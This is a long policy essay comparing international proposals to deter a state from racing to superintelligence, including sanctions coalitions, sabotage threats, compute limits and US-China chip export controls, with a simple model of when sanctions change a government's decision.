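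Members would control exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of AI services from them. They would agree in advance on red lines for AI research and the penalty for crossing each one. Penalties would rise with the seriousness of the breach, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In the most extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence, which raises the same legal problem as Article XII.

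All members would impose each penalty at the same time, which should make the threat more predictable and would spread any retaliation across the coalition. It also addresses the backsliding that Drezner found in many sanctions coalitions. An agreement fixed in advance would make leaving more embarrassing, but members could still profit from leaving, and a superpower could offer them much more than Argentina got for abandoning the 1980 grain embargo.

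The coalition's best leverage might come from a few companies. The Netherlands and South Korea could do far more damage by withholding lithography machines and memory chips than most members could with a general embargo. But the Dutch manufacturer ASML builds the light sources for its most advanced machines in California, so the United States could retaliate directly.

A state could end the penalties by joining an inspection system, for which the drafters suggest MIRI's rules. They hope each new member would make staying outside more damaging. Eventually each superpower might see that it could badly weaken its rival by joining first, and both might then prefer cooperation to racing. The drafters admit that this depends on timing, because a superpower that believes superintelligence is near and would bring total victory may accept even complete isolation for a while.

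Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives middle powers different advice. It expects superintelligence to arrive and wants them to keep enough leverage to influence how it behaves. It advises them to build factories, robots, batteries and semiconductors, which powerful AI will need, and advises those with nuclear weapons to keep the ability to retaliate after an attack. The final aim is a superintelligence that refuses to crush them. This plan does not require twenty or thirty governments to act together, but it leaves middle powers dependent on a restraint built into another country's AI.

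### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that rivals can restrain one another without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They point out that a state racing for superintelligence endangers its rivals because it could lose control of the system, which would put everybody at risk, or keep control and perhaps be able to dominate everybody else.

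Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to threaten to disrupt the project, covertly or by physically damaging it. A state that expects this has less reason to try to build superintelligence alone. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower dared launch a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return. They believe the leading AI powers are already in this position.

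In the earlier rule for whether a government starts a programme, sanctions deter it by adding to its expected costs, while the threat of sabotage deters it by reducing p, its chance of success. Sabotage does not require a vote by an international body, so no state can veto it. But each rival would decide for itself what counted as a bid for dominance.

Critics, including analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, replied in 2025 that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, whereas a state trying to stop a superintelligence project would have to strike first, before the project reached a threshold that nobody has defined, and could barely observe its progress. The target might retaliate or hide its next project, and sabotage may only delay the work. Critics add that a government that feared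 such an attack might rush to finish before it was attacked.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, allow some insight into their data centres and build them far from cities. The paper also notes that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. This case only partly supports their argument, because the United States did not attack and China tested its bomb in 1964.

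Some people who take such penalties seriously think they may need agreements to work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that countries may be unable to trust one another not to run secret projects unless they agree early to avoid secrecy. It suggests tracking AI chips and perhaps banning data centres in bunkers or on submarines. Forethought mentions a more extreme version, in which the United States would guarantee its promises by putting data centres where others could easily attack them, such as in space. A government that was confident of winning would be unlikely to offer this.

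Sabotage can also make a programme harder to monitor, as inspectors found in Iran after the strikes of June 2025. An attack on a data centre could do the same if the developer had copies of its model elsewhere.

### An agreement before deployment

Suppose a government has convincing evidence (a probability above 75 per cent) that a rival will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. The question of how it should respond is sometimes called the "rival AI deployment problem". The government could accept the deployment, threaten the rival, or negotiate an agreement beforehand.

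Supporters of negotiation consider it the least bad choice. Great powers rarely accept a serious threat to their security or status. If sanctions fail, they can escalate to covert operations, and then to military strikes if those fail too. Sanctions also tend to delay a determined state rather than stop it, and they work less well against a rich one. A newer kind of sanction would cut a country off from foreign cloud computing and data. Three American companies hold most of the world's cloud market, so the United States could impose this sanction more easily than any other country, and it would be of little use against the United States.

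Under the agreement's main terms, the rival would not deploy its system until it could prove that the system pursued the intended goals, and both sides would settle in advance what the system could be used for. Medical research and clean energy would probably be easy to agree on. Research in fundamental physics would be harder, because it might lead to new weapons. Neither side would accept a system that promoted the other's ideology.

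The rival would then have to convince others that it was keeping its word. It could give notice of large training runs, open its training data to inspection, or install controls that let a run start only if both governments approved. Supporters admit that nobody knows whether such assurances would be enough. The plan also assumes that governments can predict events two years ahead. The United States failed to do so with the first Soviet nuclear test, which came in 1949, well before most of its analysts expected it.

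Talks at that stage would concern a specific system, which is easier to negotiate about than superintelligence in general. But the leading state would have to give up an advantage it had almost secured. It would probably agree only if it feared losing control of the system or thought its rival could still stop it.

### Relying on reputation

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers what would make great powers comply with a compute limit if they could not switch off one another's chips. He assumes that China and all NATO members have signed. He argues that material penalties would then be minor, and that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputation. He adds that a good reputation is most valuable if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with countries without it, which is uncertain.

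The nuclear cases give mixed support to this view. France disliked its allies' criticism in 1995 but kept testing, and the United States faced no obvious penalty for leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. That withdrawal was lawful, though, and a government caught secretly breaking an AI agreement would probably lose more trust than one that openly left it.

Finke proposes that the limit on compute last five years, during which a new organisation would work out when it would be safe to allow more. The conditions for allowing more would have to cover loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the members could not agree on these conditions after five years, they could extend the limit for two more years or let it end.

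Finke would also let a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, compared with twelve in the MIRI draft. He has in mind a country outside the agreement that has just obtained enough chips to catch up and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest developers have taken about four months to finish one, so a longer notice period could leave members bound while an outsider overtook them. If no outsider could build frontier AI, he would drop the withdrawal clause.

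A short notice period makes the agreement easier to join but also easier to break up. Under Finke's terms, a withdrawing state would keep all its chips, so it could prepare during the four-month notice period and finish a frontier training run about a month later. Japan similarly withdrew from the Washington naval treaty of 1922, which capped the size of the main fleets. It gave the required two years' notice in 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

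### The case against any global scheme

American officials have rejected international control of AI at the United Nations, and there are substantive arguments for their position. Under the MIRI draft, a Chinese inspector could refuse to let an American company train a fairly small model, and the technical body could examine the company's code and data. American voters could not remove that inspector. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, risk leaking sensitive information, impose losses on industry and financial markets, and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule.

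A ban might also reward cheating, because a government that continued in secret while honest ones stopped would end up with the strongest systems. Research into better algorithms is especially easy to hide. A country that kept its lead would at least not have to rely on inspectors to find a rival's secret project in time.

Some people go further and argue that a lead by their own side makes the world safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a comfortable American lead would leave time to slow down and solve safety problems before rivals caught up. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued the same year for a coalition of democracies that would secure its chip supply, delay its adversaries and then share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. A lead can also make a rival more willing to negotiate, since a losing state has more to gain from a deal. Supporters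 of this view can still accept narrow agreements, such as the common tests that Amodei has since requested.

The case for a long halt depends heavily on the size of the danger. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction justifies one. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1 per cent could reasonably think that decades without better medicines and faster growth would lead to more deaths than the halt prevented. Nobody can yet measure the risk well enough to settle the disagreement.

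The argument for a lead has two serious weaknesses. First, a lead helps only if the leader uses it to slow down. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, which is little time for a hard research problem, and competition between American companies pushes them to use the lead for further progress. Second, China can make the same argument for its own lead. If both governments believe it, they will race, and each will have the reasons to consider sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. The objection to weak inspections is sound, though, and a ban without inspections that can detect cheating might be worse than no ban.

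### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Trigger | Penalties | Who decides | Route to relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft by Scher and colleagues, with MIRI's import ban | Training above 10²⁴ operations or other banned work; for chip and import bans, staying outside | Chip denial, import bans and sanctions, then sabotage or force | A US-Chinese council, though any member may act on credible evidence | Join and accept inspections; attacks stop when the banned work stops |
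| Middle-power agreement | Crossing agreed red lines; for basic trade limits, staying outside | Trade limits that rise to full economic isolation, with self-defence in extreme cases | All members together, under rules set in advance | Join the inspection system |
| Sabotage threats, as in Hendrycks and colleagues | A bid for dominance through AI | Covert disruption or physical damage | Each rival for itself | Stop the project; no formal procedure |
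| Agreement before deployment | Strong evidence that a rival will soon deploy advanced AI | None at first, with coercion as a fallback | The states that negotiate | Keep to the agreed tests and uses |
| Compute limit by Finke | Training above the limit | Mainly loss of reputation | Other governments | Agreed loosening after five years, or withdrawal with four months' notice |

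## Would sanctions deter a state that expects a decisive advantage?

Several proposals for penalising a state that builds superintelligence alone rely on sanctions. Their supporters assume that a government will give up its bid for a decisive strategic advantage if others threaten to punish it economically. That argument has five premises:

1. Other governments can detect the bid in time.
2. Together they control something the target needs.
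3. Their coalition holds together under pressure.
4. The cost of the sanctions falls before the gain arrives.
5. The target believes that stopping will bring relief.

The argument fails if any of the five premises is false. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, all five would be true only about a third of the time. In practice they are connected, since a coalition that detects a bid early also has more time to make the sanctions hurt.

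### Detecting a bid in time

For now, governments would probably notice a very large AI project. Katzke and Futerman (2024) think the scale required would likely make a race to superintelligence impossible to keep secret (*The Manhattan Trap*). Belfield (2024) calculates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*).

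This visibility may not last, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that it falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After three years at the slower rate, a developer could complete the month-long run in the earlier example with about 3,700 chips instead of 100,000. At the faster rate, a single chip could do it in two weeks. The faster rate seems unlikely to hold for three years, but even at the slower one, a fairly ordinary building could house the chips needed. Barnett adds that smuggled chips leave few records, and that governments might stockpile chips before a ban or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres.

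It is also hard to say what counts as a bid for dominance. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that several American developers openly aim to build systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks, but other governments would still have to decide when ordinary commercial development had become a national bid. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. Inspectors could tell them apart only by looking deep into a country's economic and military secrets.

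A coalition that waits for proof may therefore act too late. Barnett points out that a model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and that a state could probably never prove it had deleted every copy. The first premise is fairly safe for a huge training run in the next few years, but much less safe for a smaller project or one that improves its systems gradually.

### American controls on chips and chipmaking tools

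The main real-world test of the second premise is the American effort to keep advanced AI chips from China. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for selling China the most powerful AI chips, and said it would normally refuse them. It also restricted tools for making advanced chips and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make them. The original rule on AI chips covered only those that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China versions with slower connections, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on some of these. The department closed that gap in October 2023 and extended the controls to the specialised memory used in AI chips in December 2024.

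The Netherlands and Japan made the controls on tools much more effective. The Dutch government had withheld ASML's most advanced lithography machines from China since 2019, and in 2023 both governments began to require licences for some less advanced equipment. They acted partly under pressure from Washington, which since 2020 has claimed the right to control certain foreign products made with American parts, equipment or software. Swanson and Tobin (2025), in *China's rare-earth restrictions aim to beat US at its own game*, report that many governments resented this but cooperated because they feared losing American technology. But Chinese factories stocked up on machines that the rules did not yet cover, and China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024.

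Chinese companies also smuggled chips or rented them in other countries. NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit* cites a forecast that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made before the latest American rule. It predicted that overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027 and smuggling another 7 per cent. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a recent study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that the developers trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American law bars from export to China. The developers could have rented the chips abroad, so the patterns do not prove smuggling.

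On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting such renting. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence for its American chips if it will give Chinese companies access to the equivalent of more than about 750 H100s. A developer with 750 H100s would need more than ten years to complete a frontier training run of 10²⁶ operations, so the limit is strict if Washington can enforce it. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

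### Policy reversals and the gap between models

The United States has both tightened and loosened its controls on chip exports to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, and in July it agreed to allow them again. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the stronger H200, which was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). The government would take 25 per cent of the proceeds. By 11 May 2026 officials had approved about 880,000 of the more than 3.4 million H200s and similar AMD chips that the companies had asked to export, as Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026) reports from data released by a congressional committee.

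China then turned many of them away. Its government wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, and about 600,000 H200s ended up in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. Export controls had given China a strong reason to develop its own chip industry, and the government was now willing to forgo foreign chips to protect that industry. Threatening to withhold chips deters a country less as its need for them falls.

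Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to American ones despite export controls on advanced chips. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the gap had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money, which is good evidence that the controls slowed it down. But Chinese researchers also learn from published work and from the outputs of American models, which chip controls don't restrict.

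Whether a seven-month delay is a success depends on whether AI systems speed up AI research. If they do, a small lead could grow into a much larger one, a possibility that *Demonstrating Restraint* also raises. Otherwise, the controls have achieved a short delay at considerable cost.

The controls are weak evidence on whether sanctions can make a government give up, because Washington did not offer China chips in return for stopping anything. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the aim was "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. The United States was also trying to constrain a country that was behind it, whereas a coalition acting against a bid for superintelligence might have to stop the leader.

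### China's countermeasures

China could retaliate because it dominates the production of many critical minerals. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which was widely seen as retaliation for tighter chip controls, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, it restricted exports of seven rare earth elements. American car makers ran short of supplies within weeks, according to NDTV's *Under Cover Of Trade Truce With Trump, China Expands Economic Pressure Toolkit* (2026).

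In October 2025 Beijing went much further, claiming the right to license certain foreign-made products if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025) explains that these rules closely resembled American ones, and that a Chinese spokesman linked them to the US Affiliates Rule of 29 September, which extended American export restrictions to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted firm.

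Trump and Xi reached a truce at the end of that month. China suspended the October controls, and the United States reportedly agreed to delay the Affiliates Rule, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025). China had used economic pressure to win a concession from the leading AI power, though it was temporary and left the main chip controls in place. For about a year afterwards, under a tacit bargain, Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting minerals.

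The remote-access rule of November 2026 strained that bargain. China threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. A week later it extended its suspension of the mineral ban, but only until 27 January 2027. China may have been saving the ban, its strongest leverage, for the trade talks, or it may have feared the American response. A mineral embargo also gives buyers a reason to find other suppliers, just as the chip controls encouraged China to make its own chips.

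### What other states hold over the leader

A coalition could not impose controls like the American ones on the United States, because American companies design most AI chips and own most of the world's cloud computing. But those companies depend on foreign suppliers. Belfield notes that each of the sensitive goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies. A buyer that loses one of these companies as a supplier may therefore have no other.

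| What a coalition could withhold | Main holders | When it would hurt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Taiwan | Within months | The United States has large stocks and some production in Arizona |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Within months | The American company Micron also makes it, though mostly in Asia |
| Lithography machines, spare parts and servicing | The Netherlands, with mirrors and lasers from Germany | Months for servicing, a year or more for new machines | ASML depends on light sources made in California |
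| Chipmaking chemicals and materials | Japan | Within months, once stocks run out | Chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea would suffer too |
| Access to markets | The European Union, India, Japan and others | Quickly for company revenue | A government could pay for the programme itself |

The timings are rough, but a halt in Taiwan's shipments of finished chips would affect American data centres much sooner than a halt in ASML's machine sales, because chip factories would keep using the machines they had. In either case, the data centres would keep their existing chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the world's known AI supercomputers. An embargo could stop a project that still needed ten times more compute, but it would do little to stop one that could finish with the chips it had.

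MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, factories and cloud access could deter outsiders even if some countries didn't join. This is plausible if the United States is a member. Without the United States, the coalition would have factories and machines but few of the leading chip designers and cloud companies. Most of its factories also use American equipment and software, which Washington could cut off in retaliation. That might leave everyone short of new chips, which could still suit a coalition that only wanted to slow development.

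Closing foreign markets to the developers would work more slowly. They need revenue to pay for data centres, and many of their customers are abroad. A company facing large losses would have a reason to lobby its government for inspections. But a government that expected a decisive advantage could replace the lost revenue, as governments do for arms manufacturers in wartime.

China would be more exposed to such a coalition. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan already restrict supplies to it, and South Korea and Taiwan mostly follow American rules. The second premise is therefore stronger for a Chinese bid than for an American one, although China could retaliate by withholding minerals, and its growing chip industry makes it less dependent on foreign supplies.

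### Pressure on the coalition's members

The usual objection to a coalition against the United States is that Washington would break it up by pressuring its members one at a time. Taiwan relies on American weapons, South Korea and Japan host American troops, and the Netherlands depends on NATO. In a small example of this method, the Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and blacklisting of their companies. Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that no American government would let another country dictate its AI policy, because the issue is too polarised and too strategically important.

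The concentrated supply chain strengthens this objection, because a handful of governments hold nearly all the coalition's leverage and Washington would need to win over only one or two of them. According to research on coalitions, members also tend to leave when they benefit from leaving, especially if no international organisation holds the coalition together.

Supporters reply that the members could agree in advance on heavy penalties for leaving. This would help against small temptations, but Taiwan would fear losing American protection more than it would fear a Dutch tariff. A better reply is that the members' leaders would accept large losses if they believed the alternative was permanent subordination or human extinction. MIRI's *The Coalition* cites the wartime alliance between the Western democracies and the Soviet Union as evidence that a serious threat can unite rivals. But the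 Soviet Union joined that alliance after Germany had invaded it, whereas governments would have to act on a forecast of the danger from an AI project, and they would disagree about that forecast.

Pressure on Washington sometimes works, as China's did in 2025, but China had advantages that middle powers lack. Its government alone controlled the minerals it used as leverage, had prepared for years, and did not need American protection. Against an American bid for a decisive advantage, a coalition of middle powers would probably hold only if its members already felt in immediate danger, and by then it might be too late for economic pressure. A coalition against China would have a much better chance, because its strongest member, the United States, would be pressing the others to stay in.

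### Monthly costs against a very large prize

The fourth premise is about timing. For a decisive advantage, the original decision rule needs two changes. First, sanctions accumulate month by month and end when the state succeeds, since a state with such an advantage could force others to lift them. Second, the state might lose control of the system it builds. Assume that sanctions are certain and that they also end if the programme fails. The government then continues if

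p × [(1 − u) × V − u × D] > C + m × T

where p, V and C are the chance of success, the value of the prize and the remaining cost, as before, u is the government's own estimate of the chance of losing control of the system, D is the damage to the state if it does, m is the cost of sanctions per month and T is the number of months under sanctions.

Suppose a decisive advantage is worth 1,000, ten times as much as the bomb in the earlier example, and losing control would mean a loss of 2,000. The programme has an even chance of success, will cost another 50 and needs two more years. Sanctions cost the state 5 a month, or 120 in all. A government that sees no risk of losing control expects to gain 500 for a total cost of 170, so it continues. Sanctions would have to cost almost 19 a month, nearly four times as much, to make it stop.

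If the same government puts the chance of losing control at 25 per cent, its expected gain falls to 125. That is more than the cost of the programme but less than the combined cost of the programme and sanctions, so sanctions would stop the government. If it puts the chance at 35 per cent, the expected gain is negative, and it would stop even without sanctions.

Sanctions therefore change the decision only in a middle band, which in this example runs from 22 to 30 per cent. Below it, the government proceeds because the prize outweighs the penalty. Above it, the government is frightened enough to stop even without sanctions. The width of the band is m × T ÷ [p × (V + D)], so it grows with heavier or longer sanctions and shrinks with larger stakes.

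| Change to the example | Stops under sanctions if u is above | Stops without sanctions if u is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Sanctions twice as heavy | 14% | 30% |
| Sanctions begin only six months before success | 28% | 30% |
| Prize and damage both ten times larger | 32% | 33% |
| Sanctions also halve the chance of success | 11% | 30% |
| Sanctions also halve the chance of success and add a year | 3% | 30% |
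| Prize worth only 200 | Any value | 5% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Either late detection or very high stakes almost eliminates the band. Restrictions that make success less likely or more distant are far more effective than restrictions that only cost money. So a ban on selling memory chips would probably be more useful than a tariff that did the same economic damage, as long as the programme still needed the chips.

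The last row matters because the prize may be smaller than people expect. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with much better AI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons, or defend itself perfectly against them. If he is right, no lead in AI would let a country safely invade a nuclear power, and ordinary economic pressure might be enough to deter a state from seeking such a lead. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expected complete dominance would behave as if the prize were worth 1,000.

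Leaders who expect a decisive advantage from AI also have reason to worry about losing control of it. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI could give one state a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, and that this is when the risk of losing control should be highest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) write in *Against racing to AGI* that supporters of racing often accept the danger but expect more capable systems to help researchers control them. These supporters' estimate of u may therefore be too low for sanctions to matter. Good evidence about the risk could change more decisions than heavier penalties. In the example, a government that puts u at 20 per cent continues despite sanctions but stops if its estimate rises by three points.

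### When a rival is also racing

The rule leaves out what happens if the government stops and its rival does not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the racers' view as a table of payoffs. If neither of two states races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever its rival does.

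Suppose a coalition fines any state that races. A fine of 1.5 reduces the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2.5, so a state that expects its rival to hold back will also hold back. But if it expects the rival to race, racing still gives it 0.5 and holding back gives it 0, so only a fine above 2 would stop it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on anything but the order of the payoffs, so the exact fines mean little. Still, moderate sanctions could protect an agreement between two states that trust each other to keep it, but fail completely between two that do not.

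Sanctions on only one of the competing states could make things worse. If a coalition punished the United States while China continued, American leaders could say they were being asked to lose the race. The middle-power draft avoids this problem by applying the same red lines to both countries, although a coalition would find it harder to confront two superpowers than one.

### Whether stopping would bring relief

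The fifth premise narrows the band again. In the example, a government that puts the chance of losing control at 25 per cent would gain 75 from continuing without sanctions, and the sanctions cost 120, so it will stop only if it thinks relief is more than about 63 per cent likely. For a government that thinks relief is 50 per cent likely, the band shrinks from 22–30 per cent to 26–30 per cent.

A promise to lift sanctions would be harder to make credible for AI than for nuclear programmes. Iran could ship out uranium and let inspectors count its centrifuges. A state could not prove in the same way that it had deleted a dangerous model. The coalition would therefore have a reason to keep its sanctions, and the state could foresee this. The promise is easier to keep before such a model exists, because the state can then show that it has stopped by opening its data centres to inspectors and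 leaving some chips idle.

The chip controls have done little to make American promises believable. Washington banned a chip, permitted it, permitted a better one and then restricted Chinese companies' access to the best ones through foreign data centres. Beijing said the last step went against an understanding between the two leaders. China's reluctance to accept the H200 could reflect a belief that the supply would not last, but it could just as well reflect a wish to protect Chinese chipmakers. China has been no more generous, since it now renews its relief from mineral restrictions two months at a time.

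A standing offer, such as Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, would help. Under the agreement, a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Any government would know in advance what it had to do and what it would get, and suppliers could deliver the benefit quickly. But the plan builds on American export controls, so it offers no comparable way to discipline the United States.

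The leading state would also want to know that its rivals had stopped, because lifting sanctions would do little to make up for being overtaken. A promise of relief would therefore have to come with inspections of every serious competitor, including coalition members. This would be a much larger undertaking than the Iran deal, which limited only one country.

### The danger of escalation

Sanctions might also provoke the conflict they are meant to prevent. In July 1941 the United States froze Japan's assets and in effect cut off its oil, most of which came from America. Japan had perhaps two years of reserves. Its leaders could withdraw from China and Indochina or seize oil fields in South-East Asia before the reserves ran out, and in December they went to war. They had been considering expansion for years, but the embargo gave them a deadline. A state with a limited stock of AI chips could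 face a similar choice between giving in and using the chips quickly.

China, or any other government that depended on Taiwanese chips and feared losing them, might also be tempted to seize or destroy factories. If sanctions failed, rivals might conclude that only force was left and turn to the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* includes chip factories and research sites among the targets China might choose.

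Supporters reply that the bid itself creates this danger, as Katzke and Futerman also argue, so doing nothing is not a safe alternative. Economic pressure at least leaves time to negotiate, and a coalition can lift it but cannot undo a missile strike. This is a good reply if sanctions begin while the project is years from success and can still be paused. If they begin in the last months, they can add little to the economic cost of continuing, and the target may hurry to finish before its supplies run out.
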